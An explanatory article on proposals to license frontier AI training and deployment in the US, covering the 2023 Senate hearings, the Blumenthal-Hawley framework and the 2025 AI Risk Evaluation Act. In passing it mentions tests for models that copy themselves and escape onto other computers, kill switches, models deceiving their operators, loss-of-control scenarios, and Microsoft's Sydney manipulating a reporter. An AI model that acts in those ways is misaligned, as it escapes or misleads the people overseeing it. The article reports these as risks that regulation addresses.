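# Licensing proposals for frontier AI developers and training runs

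## What a license is and how it differs from registration, testing and liability

Licensing proposals for frontier AI would make it unlawful to train or release the most capable AI models without official permission. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments already license drivers, pharmacists, vaccines and nuclear reactors, but no US statute yet requires a license to train or release an AI model. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) lists licensing as one of the four dominant proposals for regulating AI in the United States, along with disclosure, registration and auditing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Interest then waned, but members of Congress took the idea up again in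 2026.

### The three parts of a license

Under a licensing system, legislators ban an activity for everyone but let an agency permit particular applicants to do it, usually on conditions. The agency can also revoke that permission.

The law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as permission "to do that which would otherwise be statutorily prohibited". They add that the agency must have discretion over whether to grant it, and that a court must be able to review the decision. A scheme in which officials have to approve every completed form is therefore registration, whatever it is called.

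Without a prohibition on unapproved activity, an approval is only advice, though a developer may still feel unable to ignore it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* applies the term "de facto" licensing to the events of June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of one group of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back another model temporarily. If permission cannot be withdrawn, a developer that qualifies once never has to qualify again.

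It is most useful to call a requirement a license if an official has a real decision to make before the activity can lawfully begin. The legal definition is too broad to separate licensing from registration. In the *Administrative Procedure Act*, Congress defined a license to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". Some registrations also meet the narrower test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "registers" pesticides, but Guha and colleagues note that it does so only after weighing the costs and benefits of each one.

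The decision to grant or refuse a license gives an official a good deal of power, and some lawyers object to licensing for that reason alone. The legal scholar Richard Epstein called the permit power "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system". Biber and Ruhl (2014), in the longer original version of their article, grant that the power is vast and ripe for abuse. They think the rest of Epstein's account is a caricature, because many permits are light, general ones that place little burden on the applicant. That reply is weaker for frontier AI, where most proposals involve close review of each applicant or model. It also doesn't address a problem that Biber and Ruhl themselves describe, which is that the fixed expense of getting a permit weighs most on small firms and favors companies that already hold one.

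### Training, deployment and the size of a run

Training is the computation that turns data into a model. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start with random values, and the model can do nothing useful. The developer passes enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of specialized chips, adjusting the parameters along the way. According to *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), the same model can help write software and pass the bar exam by the end of training.

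Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually to improve it at some task or change how it behaves. It is shorter and costs far less than the original training run. Fine-tuning, better prompting and connections to other software can all raise a model's capabilities after a regulator has reviewed it.

Deployment means putting the model to use. In external deployment, the developer offers it to customers, often through an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs send requests to a model on the developer's computers. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use it themselves, for example to write code or help build the next model, and the public may never hear of it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for licensing, warned that internal use and small trials with paid testers make it harder to distinguish developing a model from deploying it. A license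 that covers only public release would not apply to internal use or these trials.

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta did this with its Llama models. Open weights pose a problem for licensing because a regulator that later revokes permission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Legislators who want to cover only frontier models need some way to pick them out. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses several elements a definition could use, among them technical inputs, measured capabilities and the context of deployment. One technical input is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is

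C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

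C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A rule with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover this run. With the same number of parameters, the developer would reach the threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens. Compute is a convenient measure for a rule about training because the developer knows the parameter and token counts before training begins, although it tracks capability only loosely.

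### One developer under six rules

What a company must do before training a model above the threshold depends on whether the law requires a license, registration or testing, or only imposes liability for harm.

If liability is the only rule, a company doesn't have to do anything in advance. It pays later if its model causes harm and a court holds it responsible, and that prospect gives it an incentive to be careful. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that bear on whether that incentive is strong enough: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to administer.

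For a frontier training run, these considerations conflict. Liability is favored by the fact that the company knows its model better than any agency does, and Smith, who is sympathetic to licensing, admits that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning. But no company could pay for a pandemic, and victims might never trace their injury to a particular model. Smith attributes much of the support for licensing to worry about such severe harm, which a lawsuit can address only after it happens. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based largely on aircraft certification, argues that because the company knows more, it should have to produce the evidence before it proceeds. On this view the knowledge gap is a reason to regulate, provided the agency can understand the evidence.

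Under a notification rule, a company only has to tell the government that it plans to train a model of a certain size from a certain date, and can then start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats this notice as a first step. As risks grow, regulators could require a risk assessment before training, and eventually their own approval.

Under registration, a company enters itself or its model on an official list, with details such as the model's size, design and training data. Guha and colleagues liken this to checking a box, whereas licensing typically involves substantial review before the agency decides. Most registration proposals would ban the use of unregistered models, but the company can lift that ban on its own by filing.

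Mandatory testing requires the company, an outside auditor or a government body to examine the model. One such government body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Department of Commerce and tests AI. There is no model to test before the training run, so the duty applies during training or before deployment. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

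If the law only requires testing, a company could run the test, report an alarming score and carry on. The same groups therefore also asked for binding government safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation saw a similar gap in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, none of which required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

A power to block fills part of this gap. The company may still begin on the date it chose, but the government can order it to stop. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a blocking power with a duty of care, which would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions.

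Under a licensing regime, a company must apply, submit its evidence and wait for approval before it starts a training run. If it starts without approval, it breaks the law, even if the run never harms anyone.

### What happens when the regulator is silent

If the regulator does nothing, a developer can proceed under a blocking power but not under a license. The two can otherwise look almost the same on paper, since both may involve the same notice, evidence and authority to refuse.

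Biber and Ruhl call the two defaults "permitted until prohibited" and "prohibited until permitted". They use "permit" for systems with either default, including those in which an applicant gives notice and may go ahead unless the agency steps in. People who write about AI policy tend to use "licensing" more narrowly. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but they described only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because it requires approval before release. The narrower usage is better here because the default determines who bears the burden of delay.

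US chemicals law shows why it matters whether a company may proceed when the regulator has not made a decision. Under a 1976 statute, a manufacturer had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start when the review period ended unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk. The US drug law of 1938 similarly gave regulators 60 days to deny a new drug. In 2016 Congress reversed the default for chemicals. The manufacturer must now wait until the EPA has made a determination on its chemical and taken any action that the determination requires, according to the agency's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024).

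The agency still has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 with an extension. But if it misses the deadline, the manufacturer generally gets its fee back and still has no right to begin. According to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016), the agency had 334 notices under review when the new law took effect. The review clock had already stopped for 199 of them at the submitter's request, and the agency restarted its review of the other 135. About 90 days later, it had found 22 of those 135 unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. For 84 more, it had reached an interim finding that the chemical might be risky or that the information was insufficient.

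Every company still waiting for a final answer had asked the agency to suspend the 90-day clock. Refusing would have achieved little, since the end of the 90 days no longer gave anyone permission to manufacture.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the default alone. They come from the first three months of a new law in which Congress also made the review stricter. The agency now had to consider reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and to act when information was missing. Under the old law, it would have dropped a case whose only problem was missing information. Even so, the same mechanism applies to AI. An agency with too few engineers will block very little if developers can proceed unless it objects, but it may hold up every applicant, safe or not, if they need a license first.

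Drafting details can also change whether a proposal counts as licensing. A bill might forbid training without a license but treat an application as approved if the regulator doesn't reply within 90 days. In practice, the regulator would have 90 days to block the training, after which the developer could proceed.

### Six questions for every proposal

Two licensing bills can share a title and do very different things. Six questions bring out most of the differences.

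1. Who issues the license? Smith considers the Department of Commerce, which has experience with AI testing and export controls, the Department of Energy, which has the national laboratories, and a new agency. Technical staff, money and speed matter wherever the power sits.

2. What activity does it cover? The license could apply to running a large data center, training a model, using it internally or releasing it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concentrates on training, the release of weights and access through an API. Some proposals license the company and others license each model.

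3. What must the applicant show? Before training, it can offer only plans and forecasts. *Certified Safe* would require details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will develop and verified security measures. Before release, the applicant can also supply test results.

4. Who bears the burden of proof? This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. For nuclear reactors, the U.S. Supreme Court read the statute to require a positive finding of safety before operation. An AI bill could instead make the developer wait for an answer but oblige the agency to say yes unless it can show danger.

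5. What conditions attach? Common suggestions are protection against theft, repeated evaluations and monitoring after release. Because developers update their models often, Guha and colleagues also ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again.

6. How is permission lost? The agency may suspend a license for a time or revoke it for good. Under the Administrative Procedure Act it must normally first give the holder a chance to show or achieve compliance, a rule at issue in a shipping case before the D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court. For an AI license the hard part is what the developer may do with the model in the meantime.

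## The 2023 Senate hearings where AI licensing was proposed

Senators discussed AI licensing at two hearings of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, on May 16 and July 25, 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired both, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses in May were Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods.

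Many of the senators were receptive to licensing before anyone had worked out the details, because they regretted how Congress had handled social media. A law known as Section 230 had shielded online platforms from most liability for what their users posted, and senators of both parties thought Congress had then waited far too long to act. Blumenthal opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

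### What Altman proposed

Altman described the license differently in writing, in his opening statement and under questioning. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Congress could have chosen registration under this wording, without giving anyone the power to refuse permission. Altman also wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and publish the results. A broad group of experts and organizations would write and update the safety standards.

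Altman left registration out of the spoken version. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), quotes him suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the same activities.

Altman gave the fullest version of the licensing proposal when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman would first create a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could revoke licenses, and would enforce safety standards. Those standards would require a model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would also audit the model against the standards.

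This was a proposal for a license in the full sense, though Altman later retreated from it. The license would cover both development and release, but the tests would come only before deployment, which left unclear what a company would have to show before it started training. Altman came closest to addressing this when Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Altman replied that audits, adversarial testing and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training" mattered more than a pause. Because a model cannot be tested before it is trained, the agency would have had to judge the company's plans, its security or its earlier models, and Altman didn't say which.

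It was also unclear whether GPT-4 would have needed a license. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should be licensed, Altman said yes. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, later objected that the government could require labels on AI-generated images without an entire licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said the scheme was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, rather than for what models could do at the time. By that account, nothing OpenAI was then selling would have needed a license.

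### Compute or capability

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated, and asked Altman for a definition. Altman said the easiest option was a compute threshold, which regulators would have to raise or lower as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which would require a license for any model that could do certain things. That would be harder to write but, in his view, more accurate.

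Altman wanted licensing to cover both training and release, and he preferred a threshold based on capabilities. Such a threshold works well only for release, because a model's capabilities are unknown until it can be tested. To license training, the regulator would have to forecast the model's capabilities or use a threshold based on training compute, which can be known in advance.

Altman asked to reply later in writing, but when Ossoff pressed him for examples, he gave two impromptu ones. One was a model that can persuade or manipulate people, or influence their behavior or beliefs. The other was a model that could help create novel biological agents.

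The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with the answer to Hirono. Marcus had already told the senators about a preprint by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues on how opinionated language models change their users' views, so Altman's threshold, read literally, might have covered models already on the market. The biological example is narrower, but a regulator would still need to know how much help counts and whether the person receiving it is a novice or a trained virologist. Altman named no compute figure or pass mark at the hearing, and left the list of capabilities to Congress.

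One purpose of a threshold was to spare small developers. Altman told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He warned that an agency could impose rules only a large company could handle, or slow American industry enough for China to move ahead. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the rules keep out small competitors and do little else. A high threshold solves only part of this problem, because a startup that grew large enough to train a frontier model would face the full burden of licensing just as it began to compete with companies that already had a license.

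### Marcus's safety review

In his answer to Kennedy, Marcus proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of drugs before they go on sale. To get a license, a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system's benefits outweigh its harms. Scientifically qualified outsiders would examine the safety case. A monitoring agency would follow the product after release and have the authority to recall it. Marcus also asked for public money for research on trustworthy AI.

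Altman had tied the license to what a model can do. Marcus was more concerned with how many people would use it, and objected to companies releasing a system to 100 million people without outside review. He thought release to one million or ten million people might be acceptable, because problems would show up while they were still small. Although he had signed the pause letter, he favored a moratorium on deployment without a good safety case, and would have let research continue.

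Users are easy to count, and their number is a sensible trigger for licensing when the concern is the harms Marcus spent most time on, such as false medical advice and political manipulation, because those grow with the audience. It works poorly for biological weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause harm, and it would miss a model that a company used only internally.

Marcus's example of why a recall power was needed was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had urged a New York Times reporter to get a divorce. Marcus would have withdrawn it temporarily, as Meta had done with its earlier model Galactica, but Microsoft kept it on the market. Without a recall power, the decision was Microsoft's alone. A recall works for a chatbot like Sydney because the company runs it on its own computers, but it would do much less for a model whose weights are public.

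### IBM's case for regulating uses

Montgomery opposed the whole approach. IBM wanted what it called "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. Montgomery's written statement, which Digital Watch reproduces, compares AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane. The rules for each depend mainly on the product, not the wrench. Similarly, a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face strict ones. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems, test them for bias and tell people when they were dealing with AI.

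Montgomery told Graham that the country did not need a new agency, and that "some" AI tools might "potentially" need a license. Montgomery argued that existing regulators already had authority over their own fields. For example, a bank that discriminates in lending is responsible whether or not it used AI. Montgomery also did not want Congress to delay action on present harms while it built a new agency. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that the existing agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, returned to the subject, Montgomery softened this position and said that one could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

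Hirono raised a more basic problem, which is that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its use is not settled when the developer releases it. IBM's approach works well for lending or hiring, where a known company chooses to use AI for a known purpose and a regulator can hold it to account. It works less well against criminals who use a general-purpose model, such as someone planning a biological attack, because they would not file impact assessments. IBM's position also suited its business of selling AI to other companies for particular tasks. OpenAI was selling general-purpose models, so rules on use alone would have left much of the burden with its customers. Both companies had a commercial interest in where the rules fell, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

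### How the senators responded

Graham was the most enthusiastic about licensing. He compared it to nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a plant before anyone can build it. He wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" that could issue and revoke licenses, and he thought the threat of being put out of business would encourage companies to behave. Altman agreed that the agency should be able to revoke licenses. Neither of them discussed what would justify revoking a license, or what would happen to a model already in use. Welch later repeated the nuclear comparison and added independent testing.

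The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing, but support for an agency was broader than support for licensing. Welch proposed a digital commission that would also cover social media.

Hawley suggested that Congress let people sue instead, saying that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. The senators did not resolve this familiar choice between liability and prior approval.

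Blumenthal was more guarded than Graham in May. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He warned that if Congress created ten new agencies without enough money and scientific expertise, the companies would still "run circles" around them. He said that for every success in government regulation, one could think of five failures.

### An international inspector

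Durbin raised the problem that a US license would not bind developers in other countries. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, as a precedent. He conceded that the idea sounded naive, but argued that the United States could set standards that other countries would have reason to adopt. Advanced AI needed scarce chips from a limited supply chain, he said, and the United States had power over the companies involved. When Graham raised China, Altman said that the controls need not come from a world organization as long as they had global effect.

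Marcus also favored an international agency and thought companies might accept one to avoid training a separate model for each country's rules. Welch was more comfortable with an American agency that acted first.

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other founders of OpenAI published a fuller proposal. They wrote that an international authority would eventually need to oversee AI efforts above a certain threshold of capability or computing resources. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would have more power over developers than the agency Altman had outlined to the Senate, but the proposal depended on governments agreeing to give it access.

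### The July hearing

By July 25, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) records his list of possible rules, beginning with "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". He also wanted testing and audits, preferably by the new agency. His proposal was to license companies, whereas Altman and Marcus had mostly talked about approving models. He and Hawley developed the idea in a framework later that year. Blumenthal welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had just made at the White House, but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

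The three witnesses differed on what the government should approve. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked in his opening statement for licenses for "people and organizations". License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits, and systems with unacceptable risks would face restrictions. He also listed limits on who can access powerful AI as one of four factors governments could focus on. Under questioning, he urged governments to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models to the public, because anyone could cheaply fine-tune one to spread disinformation.

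Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, outside testing, a national agency and an international body, but did not describe how a license would work. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, described a decade of research on how people can keep control of machines more powerful than themselves, and in his spoken remarks he proposed correspondingly strict enforcement. Developers would have to build in a kill switch and use it if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. They would also have to withdraw systems that broke the rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists make a biological weapon. Russell said that the difficulty of preventing such behavior was "no excuse." Applied literally, the defamation rule could have forced every chatbot of the time off the market, since all of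 them sometimes invented facts about people.

None of the three asked for registration in their opening statements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, did so in a statement on oversight with the same title as the hearing. It wanted owners of large computing clusters to register them, so that regulators would know who could train powerful models. Developers would then need a license to deploy such a model, and would get one only if they proved it safe, secure and ethical.

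In his opening statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a "testing and auditing regime" in which new models would have to pass a rigorous set of safety tests before release, some of them run by third parties and by national security experts in government. He did not use the word "license", but the regime would amount to licensing if an official decided whether a model had passed. His comparison of AI models to cars and airplanes doesn't settle whether an official would decide, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles, while the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve an aircraft's design.

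Amodei's main evidence for urgency was a six-month study that Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. It found that existing AI tools could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. But he told the senators that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that it was hard to find everything bad a model could do without releasing it widely. He asked for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to improve the tests. Until the tests improved, a regulator could have followed Amodei's scheme fully and still approved a dangerous model.

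## The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 and the bill that followed it

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page framework for an AI law on September 8, 2023, six weeks after the July hearing. Its five headings were licensing, liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023) quotes Blumenthal calling it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections. He hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year.

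The framework's first recommendation to Congress, in the copy released by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, is headed "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body". The whole licensing proposal is in the five-sentence paragraph beneath that heading.

### Which companies it covered

The oversight body would have covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies developing models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

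By naming GPT-4, which was already on sale, the senators went further than Altman, who had wanted licensing only for much more capable systems.

The high-risk group draws more on IBM's argument for regulating uses, but the senators put the duty on whoever develops the model. That works for facial recognition, because the developer knows what the system is for, but it works less well for a small language model that a bank later adapts to screen borrowers. The developer might then need a license because of a decision the bank made after the model was released.

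### What they had to maintain

To hold a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over how it collects and handles data) and reporting adverse incidents. It would also have to register information about its models.

A company could do all four without its model having to achieve any particular result. Altman's proposal in May was stricter on this point, since it would have required models to pass their tests.

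The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Taken literally, that covers only applicants, although an agency would struggle to tell whether a company was maintaining its programs without later checks. The body would also report on technological developments and economic effects such as job losses.

The senators wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the federal body. Both had held that office. They also wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between the body and the companies it regulates. Both ideas help answer Hawley's complaint in May that agencies end up under the control of industry. Capture of the federal body matters less if a state can bring its own case. However, a state attorney general can only enforce a license that somebody else has defined,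 and the senators had not yet done so.

Hawley had suggested in May that Congress allow lawsuits instead of creating an agency. The framework included both. Its liability section would let individuals sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms, and would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI.

### Whether "register" meant a license

Under the licensing heading, the senators wrote that companies "should be required to register". A registration requirement alone would not give anyone the power to refuse a company. But the next two sentences mention "licensing requirements" and companies "seeking licenses", so the wording could mean either registration or licensing.

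Most readers at the time took the framework to require a license. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that only licensed companies would be allowed to work on models like GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) said companies would have to "apply for and receive" a license. The center, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to enact the framework.

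They were probably right about what the senators intended. Making a license depend on four programs implies that a company without them would not get one, and that a company that dropped them could lose it. There would also be little reason to audit applicants if the government had to accept all of them. But Congress could have carried out the framework in full with a registry and a checklist. The text does not explicitly ban unlicensed work or set out a procedure for revoking a license, and it gives no ground for refusing a company that has all four programs and a dangerous model.

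Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned of roughly this outcome at the subcommittee's third hearing, held on September 12 to discuss the framework. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies turn into box-checking. He praised the framework for combining several tools, but wanted Congress to ban some uses outright, including biometric surveillance in public spaces, whereas the framework would have allowed companies to use facial recognition with a license.

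### What the senators left open

The framework didn't settle which agency would issue licenses. It called for an "independent" body, which could mean independent of the president, the industry or both. The body could have been a new commission or an office inside an existing department. At the hearing, Blumenthal said there were many names for such an entity and asked the witnesses what powers it should have.

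The framework also left the threshold for a license open, since a company can't tell from the word "sophisticated" whether its own model qualifies. Ossoff, who had pressed Altman for a definition in May, asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called this one of the critical questions and gave an example of the difficulty. A university researcher might build a cheap open-source model that does only four things well, one of which is helping someone create a virus. A rule for the largest models would miss it, while a rule broad enough to catch it might require licenses from many people who don't need them.

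The framework also set no standard for refusing a license, such as the one Marcus had proposed in May, which would have required a developer to show that benefits outweigh harms. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, responded that the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license AI companies properly.

The largest gap was that the framework did not make clear which activity needed a license. It refers to companies "developing" models, which suggests that they would need a license before training, but the only testing it mentions is before deployment. Ossoff asked Brad Smith whether the license would be to train a model, to sell access to it or to deploy it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy, perhaps with a duty to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. He compared it to the way the Federal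 Aviation Administration certifies a new Boeing aircraft before United Airlines can fly it.

In that comparison, the government approves each new model. Blumenthal still spoke of licensing companies, as he had in July, which sounds like one approval for everything a company develops. OpenAI might have released GPT-5 under a company license without seeking further approval, as long as its four programs were in order, but Brad Smith's version would have required it to wait for a decision on GPT-5 itself. The framework was vague enough that both men supported it.

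William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, argued against regulating training because he thought the government could effectively regulate only use and deployment. He reasoned that the parameters of even a very large model fit on a USB drive, and that people who cannot train a model in the United States can train it elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a training license that applies in one country, but portability also weakens a deployment license, because people can carry an unlicensed model across a border. NVIDIA also had an interest in the outcome, since it sells the chips that developers use for training.

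Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and welcomed criticism. Kennedy was less hopeful and said the Senate was not nearly ready to write a bill "that looks like somebody designed it on purpose". The year ended without a licensing bill from the two senators.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence on which to base later regulation. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and developers of the largest models would have to take part.

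The bill replaces the framework's term "sophisticated" with a numerical threshold, covering any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the framework, it covers facial recognition and other high-risk uses only when the system exceeds that threshold.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition with a different threshold, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Regulators would therefore need a new act of Congress each time they wanted to adjust the threshold to account for more efficient algorithms.

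A covered developer would have to participate in the program and give the Secretary any materials and information the Secretary requests and needs to run it. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, along with details of how the company trained it. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting both requirements, and violations would carry daily fines.

The program would then test the models, partly in classified settings. Its red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. The tests would estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident, such as a foreign adversary using the model as a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, or the model deceiving the people who run it. They would also estimate the likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines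 so broadly that it includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". This breadth does little harm in a research program, but it would make a poor standard for refusing a license, because ordinary chatbots disregard instructions every day and almost every model would fail.

The bill omits much of the 2023 framework. The senators replaced the independent oversight body with an existing department, and Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gave the department no new money. The bill does not require companies to maintain any of the four programs, gives state attorneys general no role, and has no conflict-of-interest rules.

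### Whether a developer that takes part could be refused

Press reports suggested that the government would have to approve each model. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described "required safety criteria" and fines for operating without government clearance. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that developers would submit information to the Energy Department "for testing and approval".

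The bill sets no safety criteria and does not require the department to approve a model before release. It bans deployment only when a developer fails to participate or to hand over materials, regardless of how the model performs. After testing, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them. The developer could release the model the next day without breaking this law, even if the report found that the model was likely to help terrorists.

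The sponsors described the bill more modestly than the press did. Senator Josh Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would have to submit product information to the department before deploying their technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned about superintelligent AI, similarly calls the rule "disclosure before deployment" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). It welcomed the bill as a first step.

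The department might still be able to delay a release. The bill doesn't define "participate", which could mean signing up and answering requests, or waiting until the tests are finished. It also sets no deadline for the tests or the report. A department that adopted the second reading could hold a model back for months. It could also keep asking for more material, since a developer that fails to supply it is out of compliance. A court might reject endless requests, because the material has to be necessary for the program. The bill gives the department no power to rule that a model is too dangerous, so an official who wanted to stop one would have to do it by delay.

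The bill would therefore mandate testing and disclosure and ban deployment by companies that don't cooperate, but it leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and update it every year. Another part of the bill would direct the program to develop options for preventing or managing the development of superintelligence, including possible nationalization. Chemical Facility Security News said the program amounted to de facto regulation and was certain to become formal regulation. That may be so, but Congress would have to pass another law before the department could refuse anyone a license.

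### Training and internal use

MIRI mainly criticized the bill for requiring no disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights, so internal use would not trigger the ban.

The bill is less clear about training. Its definition of a covered developer includes one "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the department could argue that a company has to cooperate from the start. But a system counts as advanced only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and no such system exists until the run has passed that figure. After that, the department could plausibly request the weights of an unreleased model, but it would have no power to stop the run.

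The bill's timing also has gaps. The ban on deployment would take effect immediately, although the program could take 90 days to set up. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban has no end date. Read literally, the bill would make compliance impossible before the program began and after it ended, because developers would have no program to join. The senators almost certainly did not intend this, and a committee would normally fix such problems when it revised the bill.

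### The push for a vote in September 2026

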